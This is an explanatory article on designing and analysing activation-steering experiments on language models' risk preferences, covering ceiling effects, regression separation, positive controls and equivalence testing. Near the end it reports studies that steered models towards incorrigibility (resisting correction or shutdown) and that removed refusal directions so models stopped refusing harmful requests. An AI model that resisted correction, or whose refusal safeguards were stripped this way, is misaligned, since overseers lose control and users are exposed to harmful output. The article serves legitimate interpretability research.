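Sampling temperature also matters because it divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a model with a mild preference for the gamble, at log-odds of 1, would choose it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. Unanimous answers may therefore result from the low temperature rather than a strong preference.

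Drug researchers have the same difficulty when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns them against concluding that the drug does not cause the side effect, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it and how many patients the trial followed.

### Why logistic regression breaks down

The standard way to estimate a shift in log-odds from sampled answers is logistic regression, which fits

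ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × s

where s is 1 for steered answers and 0 for unsteered ones. β₀ is then the baseline log-odds and β₁ is the shift. With only these two conditions, the best-fitting shift is

β₁ = ln[(R₁/S₁) / (R₀/S₀)]

where R and S count the risky and safe answers, with the subscript 1 for steered and 0 for unsteered.

If all 100 unsteered answers are risky, S₀ is zero and the formula has no finite value. If 95 of the 100 steered answers are then risky, the regression fits best with an infinite baseline and an infinitely large fall. If all the steered answers are risky too, the baseline is still infinite and every finite shift fits equally well. Statisticians call this problem separation. Software may still print a number because the fitting procedure has to stop eventually, but *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* notes that estimates from separated data can vary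 considerably between programs.

A common remedy is Firth's correction, a penalty on extreme estimates that keeps them finite. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, explain that for a two-by-two table it amounts to adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. With 100 answers per condition, the estimated shift in log-odds is −2.4 if risky answers fall from 100 to 95 after steering, and 0 if they stay at 100.

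The correction gives zero because the two rows of counts are identical, so that zero is not evidence that the vector did nothing. The estimated baseline also comes largely from the correction: 100 unanimous answers give log-odds of 5.3 and 1,000 give 7.6, whether the true value is 9 or 15. If the true baseline was 10, the fall to 95% was a shift of about −7, nearly three times the estimate. The correction also predicts a safe rate of about 0.5% where the researcher observed none. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) describes this tendency to overestimate rare outcomes and proposes adjustments that restore the observed average.

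An alternative to Firth's correction is to collect more answers until a safe one appears. Šinkovec and colleagues compared the two strategies in simulated medical data and recommend the correction, because sampling until the separation disappeared took up to 11.8 times the original sample on average. They assumed that separation arose by chance in a small sample, but with a language model it can be a lasting property of the prompt. At log-odds of 10 for the risky option, the model makes one safe choice in about 22,000 answers, so collecting more data is impractical and the correction has very little variation in the answers to use.

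### How many answers a shift needs

Even without separation, a high baseline makes the same shift much more expensive to detect. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of answers needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the choice probabilities before and after steering. The table applies this to a shift of 1 in the log-odds.

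| Baseline probability | Answers per condition, shift of −1 | Answers per condition, shift of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 66 |
| 99% | About 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| 99.995% | About 218,000 | About 592,000 |

Answers vary less near the ceiling, which helps detection, but the change in probability shrinks faster. A shift of −1 in log-odds lowers the probability by only 1.7 points from 99%, compared with 23 points from 50%. An experiment with 100 answers per condition would probably detect the shift from a baseline of 50% and miss it from 99%. The figures for high baselines are approximate because the formula relies on the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticise. At 99%, even 1,000 answers would include only about ten safe choices.

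### Positive controls

A positive control is a test with a known or expected effect, included to check that the experiment could have detected one. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans before data collection, asks authors to specify such checks in advance, including positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects. The checks must be independent of the hypothesis, and the platform can reject a study that fails a crucial one, no matter how well the authors carried it out.

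Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used a positive control to support a null result on medical questions. The study concerned questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly when sampled repeatedly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could partly recognise these failures from the activations. Liu then tried to correct them with 29 steering configurations on 1,273 exam questions, but none reliably improved accuracy.

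A bug could have produced the same result, such as code that never added the vector. Liu therefore ran the same code with a refusal vector built from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts. Without steering, the model refused 4 of 50 borderline prompts (8%). Steering towards refusal raised this to 9 (18%) at the best combination of layer and multiplier. With steering towards compliance, the model refused between 3 and 5.

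The compliance result shows a floor effect in a positive control. The rise in the refusal rate from 8% to 18% is a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds. An equal shift downwards would have lowered the rate to about 3%, or from four refusals in 50 prompts to about two. With so few prompts, that drop cannot be distinguished from no change. Comparing the two steering directions on each prompt gives better evidence. Seven prompts drew more refusals under steering towards refusal than under steering towards compliance, and none drew fewer. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

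The control makes a broken implementation unlikely, but it does not show that steering could have improved medical accuracy. Liu acknowledges that it tests the code, not the difficulty of the task. The control also used later layers and larger multipliers than the main experiment.

Other results in the study show that the accuracy score could register an effect in either direction. Accuracy was about two thirds without steering, so it had room to rise or fall. One kind of steering lowered it by 12.1 percentage points, and a small trained network that adjusted the activations raised it by 2.8.

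Between 38% and 56% of answers changed under steering, though the gains and losses often cancelled out in the average. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, but probably not all of them, because only 25% of answers changed when Liu used the trained network with the same sampling settings. The medical null result therefore shows that steering failed to improve accuracy, not that it had no effect.

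A control like the one on refusals would show that the code adds a vector. The main doubt would remain for a gamble at the ceiling, because the choice probability might still not reflect the vector's effect. The control therefore has to use the same gamble and the same score.

### Steering wagers in Gemma 3 4B

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a null result on risk-taking that did not depend on a choice between two options. The paper studies the realization effect, a finding about how people gamble after a gain or loss. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in a share they still hold, and less after a loss they have realised by settling the account.

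Walsh and Barkett built a vector from 756 matched pairs of prompts, using activations from layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small model. They subtracted the average activation for open, paper outcomes from the average for closed, realised ones. The activations did carry the distinction, since the realised prompt lay further along the vector than its paper counterpart in 91% of the pairs they held back for validation.

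They then scaled the vector to length one and added it at the last token position while the model answered 648 prompts about casinos and investments. The model had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Positive multipliers pushed towards "realised" and the negative one towards "paper". The table gives the changes from the unsteered answers to the same prompts.

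| Multiplier | Prompts compared | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

The mean wager rose slightly at every multiplier, including the negative one. If the vector controlled risk-taking, positive and negative multipliers should have moved the mean in opposite directions. Walsh and Barkett regard the absence of this reversal, along with the zero medians, as their main evidence against control.

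The risk preferences fit that description less well. They rose under the negative multiplier and fell increasingly under the larger positive ones, as expected from the human effect after a loss. The total range is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and without confidence intervals we cannot tell whether the change is more than noise. If the change is real, the vector had an effect, though perhaps one too small to matter.

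It is uncertain whether the baselines left room for wagers to move, because Walsh and Barkett do not report the unsteered wagers. They do report that wagers were 84 francs higher, on average, for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's activation along the vector. So wagers must have differed considerably between prompts, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them were at 1 or 1,000. If most were in the lower part of the scale, the rise under both signs could simply mean that steering disrupted some answers, because a wager of 50 can fall by at most 49 francs but rise by 950.

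The model's answer can be saturated even when its wager has room to rise or fall. If the model gives the token "100" a probability of 99.9%, a large shift in log-odds may leave the written number unchanged. The median change would then be zero even though the wager was far from either limit. Token probabilities for the numbers would show whether this happened, but the analysis used only the written answers.

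The steering may also have been too weak. The realised and paper versions of the wager prompts differed by an average of 137 along the vector, and the pairs used to build the vector differed by an average of 417. If those figures were measured with the vector scaled to length one, as it was for steering, a multiplier of 50 moved the activation by only 50, much less than either difference. Walsh and Barkett argue that weakness cannot explain the null result because a negative multiplier should still have produced some reversal, but steering too weak to change most of the written numbers would not produce a visible one.

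Their positive control only partly succeeded. They asked the model to classify each prompt as "realised" or "paper" and compared the probabilities of the two labels. The model labelled 14.0% of prompts "realised" without steering, 19.8% at a multiplier of +100 and 12.0% at −100. Both shifts were in the expected direction, but accuracy was close to chance throughout, some prompts contained the instruction twice, and the control used a slightly different vector, built from all the pairs.

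Missing answers are another problem. At a multiplier of −50, about a third of the replies did not contain exactly two whole numbers, and about a quarter of the prompts dropped out of the comparison. If steering changed those replies most, the remaining ones understate its effect.

Despite these faults, this null is stronger evidence than the one in Gemma-2-2B that a vector failed to change behaviour. It rests on more than 470 prompts per multiplier instead of four gambles, the outcome could probably move both ways, and the size of the changes was recorded. It is weaker evidence about steering risk preferences, because the vector represented whether an outcome was settled rather than an appetite for risk. The vector could change wagers only if the model's wagers depended on that distinction. In a separate test of 25 pooled models without steering, larger realised losses raised wagers, the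 opposite of the human pattern. The steering experiment also covered only one layer and one token position.

### A vector that moved Llama but not its reasoning-trained relative

A null result is easier to interpret when the same procedure works in a similar model. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek trained the second model, which has the same architecture, on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. The test questions contain traps based on human biases, such as ignoring how common something is to begin with. The lure rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the tempting wrong answer.

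On the three question types where the models were most vulnerable, steering moved Llama's lure rate steadily between 31% and 69%, with multipliers from +5 to −5. In the distilled model, the rate varied by at most 5 percentage points with no consistent trend, although a probe could still read the distinction from its activations.

Llama's range corresponds to shifts of about 0.8 in log-odds on either side of 50%. The distilled model's lure rate over all 470 questions was 25.5%, compared with 33.2% for Llama. From 25.5%, the same shifts would have moved the rate down to about 13% or up to about 43%, a range of 30 points. A range of only 5 points would require a baseline below about 3% or above about 97%.

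The abstract does not give the relevant baseline, which is the one on the three steered types. It describes the distilled model as still highly vulnerable on two of them, so a floor effect is unlikely there, but the rate could conceivably be close to the ceiling. A floor or ceiling effect is therefore not the most likely explanation for the null result, though individual questions could still be saturated even if the average is in the middle of the scale.

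A weak push is at least as plausible an explanation as a ceiling effect. In additional runs that steered at other points in the text, Liu and Sreedhar measured how much the vector changed the model's next-token predictions at the end of the prompt, and the change was close to zero. This suggests that the vector had almost no effect in those runs, rather than an effect that the lure rate hid. They therefore conclude only that a fixed vector that steers Llama can fail in the distilled model, and that stronger or more adaptive steering might work.

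In the same project, a null result would have meant very little for the reasoning form of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its lure rate was 0.4%, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary form, so a vector meant to make it less biased could lower the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test cannot support the claim that an effect is negligible, because a non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect a large one. PCI Registered Reports advises authors who want evidence of absence to consider equivalence testing or a Bayesian analysis.

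In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect below the negative margin and the other to rule out an effect above the positive margin. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

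Liu chose a margin of 2.5 percentage points for the medical questions, half of what the study considered the smallest important improvement. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +2.0, so it narrowly passed the equivalence test (p = 0.039). Liu puts the test's power at about 20%, so even a vector with no effect would pass only about one time in five. Liu adds that near-zero results from 29 configurations would be almost impossible if the true effects were as large as the margin. That calculation probably overstates the evidence, because the configurations used many of the same questions and similar vectors, so their results are not independent.

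The interval around a mean change matters as much as the mean itself. If 50 francs were the smallest change that mattered, all of Walsh and Barkett's mean changes would be well below it. But a mean change of 15 francs could have an interval of ±10 or ±60, and only the narrower one would rule out a change that matters.

Near the ceiling, an equivalence test on probabilities can be too easy to pass. Suppose all 100 answers are risky without steering and all 100 are risky with it. The difference in probability is then almost certainly less than 5 points, which supports equivalence at that margin. In that case steering made little practical difference to this gamble, but it could still have lowered the log-odds from 10 to 4.

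A Bayesian analysis shows how little evidence a null result provides by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the baseline log-odds of a risky answer are 10 and steering does nothing, the chance that all 100 answers are risky is 99.5%. If steering lowers the log-odds by 3, the chance is still 91%. The ratio of these chances, called a Bayes factor, is only 1.09, so the result barely distinguishes between the hypotheses.

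A null result can support the claim that the vector did nothing only if the margin is in log-odds. If researchers read the logits directly, the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the shift varies between prompts. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 1 across gambles and the margin is 0.5. With about 35 gambles, an ineffective vector would have an 80% chance of passing. With four, the 90% interval would extend about 1.2 on either side of the average, so even an average shift of exactly zero would fail.

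## Designing an experiment that leaves room for an effect

A researcher can check for a ceiling before steering, using only the unsteered model and a list of gambles. If the researcher reads token probabilities, each prompt requires a single pass through the model. Zhu and colleagues might have needed only a few hundred more prompts to find gambles on which Gemma-2-2B was less certain.

### Measure the baseline with the labels both ways round

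The researcher should measure the baseline in log-odds, and do so twice for each gamble: once with the gamble as option A and once with it as option B. A single measurement mixes the model's preference for the gamble with its label bias, which in some models is strong enough to produce a reported 100% by itself. Let L_A be the log-odds of choosing the gamble when it is option A, and L_B the log-odds when it is option B. If r is the preference for the gamble and b is the bias towards "A", then

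L_A = r + b and L_B = r − b

because the bias favours the gamble in one version and the sure amount in the other. Half the sum and half the difference separate the two:

r = (L_A + L_B)/2 and b = (L_A − L_B)/2

Suppose two models both have an L_A of 8, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97% (all the numbers here are invented). In the first model L_B is 2, so r is 5 and b is 3, and the model does favour the gamble. In the second L_B is −6, so r is 1 and b is 7, which means that nearly all of the model's apparent certainty comes from label bias.

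Averaging the two probabilities can hide a steering effect when the model has a strong label bias. A model with a bias of 6 log-odds toward option A and no preference for risk chooses the gamble 99.75% of the time when it is option A and 0.25% of the time when it is option B. The average is 50%, which looks like an ideal baseline. If steering then adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing the gamble, the two probabilities become 99.99% and 4.7%, and their average rises only to about 52%. The average of the two log-odds rises from 0 to 3, which is the whole effect.

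The same calculation cancels the effect of a vector that pushes the model towards a letter. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds of "A" whatever the options are, L_A rises by 3, L_B falls by 3, and r does not change. If the gamble were always option A, this would look like a large increase in risk-seeking.

The method assumes that label bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in both versions of a prompt. A researcher can check this roughly by calculating b for several gambles, which should give similar values. If option A always comes first, b combines a bias towards the letter with a bias towards the first position. Separating the two biases takes four versions of each prompt instead of two, but an experiment on risk rarely needs to separate them.

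Other designs balance their answers in a similar way. Bigelow and colleagues used persona statements for which "Yes" was the fitting answer half the time and "No" the other half, so a model's habit of agreeing can't be mistaken for the persona. Mikaelson and colleagues presented every choice equally often in both orders. Reversing the order didn't change the switch point for three of their four frontier models, but it moved Claude Opus 5's by 0.95 tokens, on a gamble worth 10 tokens on average.

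### Check that the model weighs the outcomes

The next step is to offer a choice that has a right answer, such as a sure $4,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble can at best match the sure amount, so even a model that likes risk has no reason to take it. Economists call the sure amount the dominant option. A model that still prefers the gamble is not weighing the outcomes, so steering its choices would reveal little about its attitude to risk.

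Choices between losses need a different check. An 80% chance of losing $4,000 is better than a sure loss of $4,000, so a model that always gambles would pass by accident. The sure option should instead be losing nothing, which dominates any gamble on a loss.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that simply picks the larger dollar figure could pass through label bias or chance when both options mention $4,000. Offering a 5% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,900 would expose this rule, because the model would still gamble, and the only other explanation would be an implausibly strong appetite for risk.

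The check takes two prompts per gamble, one for each labelling, and is worth repeating under steering. A more risk-seeking model should still reject a dominated gamble. If positive steering makes the model accept one, either the vector pushes the model toward the gamble for some reason other than risk, or the steering has damaged the model's ability to understand the question.

### Vary the sure amount

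A model that always prefers an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000 may sometimes choose a sure $3,700 instead. A researcher can find the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it chooses the gamble half the time, by raising the sure amount in steps. Zhu and colleagues asked their models to state their certainty equivalents directly when they built one of their vectors. Inferring it from choices takes more prompts, but it measures the behaviour that the steering is supposed to change.

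As an invented example, suppose that a model's log-odds of taking this gamble, after correcting for label bias, are

(3,900 − sure amount)/100

The indifference point is $3,900. Suppose negative steering lowers it by $300, to $3,600, which lowers the log-odds of choosing the risky option by 3 at every sure amount.

| Sure amount | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
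|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 9 | 0.9999 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| $3,300 | 6 | 0.9975 | 3 | 0.95 |
| $3,600 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $3,900 | 0 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.05 |
| $4,000 | −1 | 0.27 | −4 | 0.02 |

The effect is invisible at $3,000, the amount Zhu and colleagues used, but at $3,900 it moves the model from indifference to a strong preference for the sure amount. If positive steering also raised the indifference point by $300, steerability by their formula would be about 0.002 at $3,000 and 0.91 at $3,900. The last row gives reason for caution about this model, because it shows the model taking a dominated gamble 27% of the time.

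Steering in a single direction changes the probability most when the sure amount is $3,750, halfway between the two indifference points, where the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.18. But a researcher can't choose that amount without knowing the effect in advance, and the unsteered indifference point leaves equal room for the probability to rise or fall.

Testing several sure amounts also shows how steering changed the model's choices. Suppose that strong steering halves all the log-odds, as it might if it obscured part of the prompt. At $3,000 the probability of choosing the gamble would fall from 99.99% to 98.9%, which could be mistaken for a slight increase in caution. The indifference point would still be $3,900, but the curve around it would be flatter. A vector that amplifies existing preferences would also leave the indifference point in place, but it would make the curve steeper.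 The indifference point should move only if steering changes how much the model values the gamble relative to the sure amount.

### Fit the curve and space the amounts

To estimate the indifference point, Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the share of sure choices at each amount:

log-odds of the sure option = β₀ + β₁ × sure amount

The curve crosses 50% where the sure amount equals −β₀/β₁. The usual difficulty with logistic regression near a ceiling is that the model's choices are so consistent that the separate coefficients are hard to estimate, but their ratio remains usable.

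They ask about each sure amount in a separate prompt, without mentioning the others, so that the range can't influence the answer. This matters for some models. Switching between showing the amounts together and showing them separately changed Claude Opus 5's switch point by 1.46 tokens, more than reversing the options did. Steered and unsteered runs therefore need the same format.

Varying the sure amount doesn't help if the steps are too wide. When GPT-5.6 Sol decides for itself, Mikaelson and colleagues estimate an indifference point of 9.50 tokens, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers almost the entire gap between two neighbouring amounts, 9 and 10. Steering could move the true point from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similarly sharp switch in Qwen3 with thinking mode on, at the point where the gamble and the sure amount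 have the same expected value.

A researcher can fix this by starting with wide steps and then repeatedly halving the gap in which the model switches. Seven halvings narrow a gap of one token to less than 0.01 tokens. With two labellings, this takes 14 more prompts if the researcher can read log-odds, or several hundred more answers if the researcher has to sample each prompt 50 times.

The share of sure choices also has to rise steadily with the sure amount. Otherwise it may cross 50% more than once, or the fitted curve may cross at a meaningless point. Mikaelson and colleagues discard such cases. One of them, from the small model Qwen3-8B, would have been the largest shift in that part of their study, at about 4 tokens. Steering can easily make a model's answers inconsistent in this way, so a large change in the indifference point is weak evidence without the curve used to calculate it.

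### An indifference point that steering moved

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on Llama-3.3-70B. They kept the sure amount at 50 tokens and varied the prize in a 50/50 gamble. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble at a prize of 100 tokens. The unsteered model switched at about 125, so it was somewhat risk-averse.

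With two risk-related sparse autoencoder features strengthened, the model switched to gambling at a prize of about 65 to 70 tokens. A test with a single prize of 150 tokens would probably have missed this effect, because the model would mostly have gambled both with and without steering. At a prize of 100 tokens, the same intervention reversed the model's usual choice.

Fan and colleagues also steered with the direction that a probe had learned from the model's own choices. By adjusting the multiplier, they could set the switching point almost anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. But part of this range fails the dominance check. With a switching point of 30, the steered model would usually give up a sure 50 tokens for a gamble that could win at most 40.

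A taste for risk, however strong, can't explain that result, but the probe's training might. The researchers labelled each training example by whether the unsteered model had gambled, and the model gambled mainly when the prize was large. The probe may therefore have learned to detect a large prize, in which case steering made small prizes look large to the model. Steering with the autoencoder features moved the switching point less, and it stayed above 50 tokens, where gambling can still make sense.

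### Graded answers and larger sets of questions

Some questions about risk do not include a guaranteed payoff that a researcher can vary. In those cases, the researcher can ask for a graded answer, such as a rating from 1 to 7 or a wager. Steering changed Gemma-2-2B's ratings but not its choices. However, a rating of how risky an activity is may not reflect willingness to take the risk, whereas a wager is closer to a choice.

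A graded scale helps only if the model spreads its probability over several answers. Suppose that steering raises the log-odds of each rating over the one below it by a small amount d. The mean rating then rises by about

d × variance of the rating

where the variance comes from the model's own probabilities for the seven numbers. This is the general form of the slope p(1 − p) for two options. In an invented example, one model gives "5" a probability of 99% and splits the rest between "4" and "6". Another gives the same three ratings 30%, 40% and 30%, in order. Both have a mean of 5, in the upper middle of the scale, but the variances are 0.01 and 0.6. With d equal to 1, the first mean rises by 0.01 and the second by 0.53. So the researcher should look at the spread of the baseline as well as its average.

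Graded answers also fail more often. When Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma 3 4B's wagers at a multiplier of −50, the model gave unusable replies to 106 of the 216 prompts written by Claude Sonnet and 46 of the 216 written by GPT-5.4. A trial run with and without steering would reveal such prompts before the main experiment.

Using more items helps whatever the answer format. With only four gambles, a quirk in the wording of one can affect a quarter of the result, and the average shift remains imprecise even if the researcher measures each gamble's shift exactly. Varying the stakes also helps. Mikaelson and colleagues found that as the average value of their gambles rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount Claude Sonnet 5 accepted for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%, so an indifference point at one stake does not establish the model's attitude to risk at another.

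Researchers who trained Gemma 3 12B to favour either risky or safe options used a more varied set of 288 questions. One question offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and a meme that could get 1,000 or none. The researchers assigned the answer letters at random and kept a fifth of the questions for testing. On those test questions, the trained models gave the intended type of answer about 97% of the time.

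A varied set of questions makes it less likely that every item is at the ceiling for the same reason, but it does not guarantee room for an effect. The trained models are poorly suited to testing further steering in the direction of their training, because they are already close to the limit. The meme question gives no odds for the 1,000 likes, so nobody can calculate its expected value. A sensible compromise is to measure the effect on a large set of numerical gambles and use everyday questions to test whether it generalises.

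### Context that moves the baseline

If changing the options does not leave room for an effect, changing the rest of the prompt might. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering add together in log-odds, which suggests putting enough examples of cautious choices in the prompt to bring the model's rate of risky choices near 50% before steering.

The method may not transfer from personas to gambles. Fan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B six worked examples of lottery choices and varied the share in which the gamble was chosen, from none to all. The model's switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. The examples included reasoning, so the model may have learned from them to calculate the expected value, regardless of which option was chosen.

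Telling the model who benefits from its choice can have a larger effect. When Mikaelson and colleagues told Kimi K3 that it was choosing for a human, its indifference point fell from 9.60 tokens to 7.76. If the sure amount is 9 tokens, this shift changes the model's preference from the gamble to the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol's indifference point did not change, so this method also depends on the model.

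Changing the context is easy, but it also changes what the experiment measures. If a vector shifts a model's choices when it is choosing for someone else, the vector may be acting on the model's representation of that person's wishes rather than on the model's own preference. Varying the sure amount changes the task less, so it is the better option to try first.

### Steer in both directions, at several strengths

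Once the baseline leaves room, the researcher needs to test several multipliers on both sides of zero. With only one large pair, such as −900 and +900, the researcher cannot tell whether the response rose steadily or had already broken down. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker response they saw at large multipliers to activations leaving their normal range, so the strongest setting may be less informative than a moderate one.

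Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe a reproducible way to set steering strength in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. For each model and behaviour, they tried multipliers at regular intervals from −2 to 2 and kept the largest one in the range where the effect was still growing steadily. They built their vectors from 800 pairs of examples and tested them on 200 others.

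The researcher should record the combined probability of "A" and "B" at each multiplier, since the choice probability can look normal after the model has stopped answering. A short test of general ability also helps show whether steering has damaged the model. Anderson and colleagues used TinyMMLU, which has 100 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and found little damage. A test that small would reveal a collapse but could miss a drop of a few percentage points.

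Each of these steps multiplies the number of readings, but the total is manageable. With 35 gambles, 10 sure amounts, two labellings and nine multipliers including zero, an experiment needs 6,300 readings at one layer. That is about twice the number of choices that Zhu and colleagues collected to build one of their vectors. Searching all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take about 164,000 readings, so it makes sense to choose the layer using a small, separate set of gambles. Sampling 50 answers per reading would take 50 times as much computation, so the researcher might have to use fewer amounts and multipliers.

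### How other studies found room

Anderson and colleagues faced a similar problem with corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Their three models were already highly corrigible, and steering them to be more corrigible changed little. They therefore steered towards incorrigibility instead, which had a strong effect.

Reversing the steering direction avoids the limit of the scale but not saturation. It also tests a different effect, because a vector that can weaken corrigibility may not be able to strengthen it.

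The ceiling may not have caused the weak result. Anderson and colleagues' standard score is the difference between the logits of the two answers, which has no upper limit, even as the probability of one answer approaches 100%. If they measured the weak response with that score, the vector really shifted the log-odds less in one direction than in the other.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested both inducing and preventing refusals, using different prompts for each. To test whether steering could induce refusals, they used 50 harmless requests that models normally answer. To test whether removing a direction from the activations could prevent refusals, they used four sets of 50 prompts that models normally refuse. Some contained harmful requests, some an instruction to refuse, and some both. They used validation data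 to choose the layer and strength for inducing refusals, then measured the result on test data.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended change. When Wang and colleagues removed the general refusal directions they had found in Qwen2.5-3B, the model refused less often, but many of its replies became incoherent. Counting only refusals would have made the steering look successful.

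Starting each test at the end of the scale opposite the expected change gives the most headroom, but the response curve is flat at both ends. An instruction to refuse everything, for example, could make refusal so certain that an effective intervention would produce no measurable change. This might help explain why a steering direction that prevented refusals of harmful requests did little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that came with such an instruction.

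A ceiling effect cannot explain another of the null results. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the directions for general refusal failed on all four sets of requests, including plain harmful ones. Removing the direction for safety refusals worked on those same plain harmful requests, so there was room for an effect.

An experiment on gambles could offer some sure amounts a little below the indifference point, where the model usually gambles, and some a little above it, where it usually doesn't. Baseline gambling rates of around 80% and 20% would leave plenty of room for steering to lower the first or raise the second, without starting on the flat part of the curve.

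### When choosing items by their baseline misleads

Choosing gambles because their measured baselines are near 50% can produce an apparent effect where there is none. In an invented example, a model takes each of 1,000 gambles 90% of the time, and a researcher samples 10 answers to each. By chance, about 70 of the gambles will get only five to seven risky answers. The researcher selects these, and their measured baseline averages 68%. When the researcher samples them again under a vector that does nothing, the rate returns to 90%, an apparent gain of 22 percentage points.

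Using one set of answers to choose the gambles and a fresh set to measure their baselines keeps sampling noise in the selection from biasing the baselines. This requires twice as many unsteered runs. Token probabilities have no sampling noise, but a smaller bias remains because a gamble may be near 50% only because of the prompt's exact wording. Measuring the baseline on a reworded prompt guards against that.

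The rule for selecting gambles should depend only on the model's unsteered behaviour. If a researcher drops gambles because steering failed on them, the results on the rest will make steering look more effective than it is. Choosing layers and multipliers on the test items causes the same bias.

Even a fair selection rule limits what the result applies to. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that models rarely adopt at first but adopt almost completely within 128 examples, because they wanted to see the whole curve. Anderson and colleagues chose behaviours that were easy to steer, to see what corrupted data would do to working vectors. Both choices suit their purpose, but neither study can show how often steering works on behaviours in general. Likewise, a result from gambles near 50% applies to choices on which the model is undecided, and it helps readers to know how many gambles the researcher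 discarded to find them.

### Whether a mid-range result carries over

A model in use may be nearly certain about most of the choices it faces. If steering lowers the rate of risky choices from 50% to 5%, that doesn't show it would change a choice the model makes 99.99% of the time. In the invented example with a sure $3,000, the same steering would only move the model from taking the sure amount about once in 8,100 choices to about once in 400.

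That prediction assumes that the shift of 3 is the same at both amounts, and the evidence for a constant shift is weakest near the ceiling. The researcher can test this directly by comparing the shift in log-odds at $3,900 with the shift at $3,600, $3,300 and $3,000. If it shrinks from 3 to 1 as the sure amount falls, the mid-range result overstates the vector's effect on confident choices. The test requires no new prompts, but the researcher must use log-odds rather than sampled choices, because hardly any sample would be large enough to measure the change at $3,000.

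The objection also applies to the task itself. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent or in situations that matter for safety. Leaving room for an effect doesn't solve this problem. A researcher who wants to make an AI trading system more cautious should use the lottery to check whether the vector works at all, then test it on trading decisions, including ones the system makes with near-certainty.

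### A reporting checklist

A report of a steering experiment on risk should give:

- the exact prompts, including which option was "A" and which came first;
- the baseline log-odds of every gamble under both labellings, or the number of risky and safe answers if the researcher sampled them;
- the results of the dominance check, with and without steering;
- the indifference points, with their intervals and the spacing of the sure amounts;
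- the layer, every multiplier tried in both directions, and the length of the push relative to the activations;
- the log-odds and probabilities at each multiplier, not just a steerability score;
- the combined probability of the answer letters, or the share of unusable replies;
- the rule for choosing gambles, the number discarded, and whether the final baselines come from fresh data;
- the result of a positive control, and the smallest effect that the researcher decided in advance would matter.
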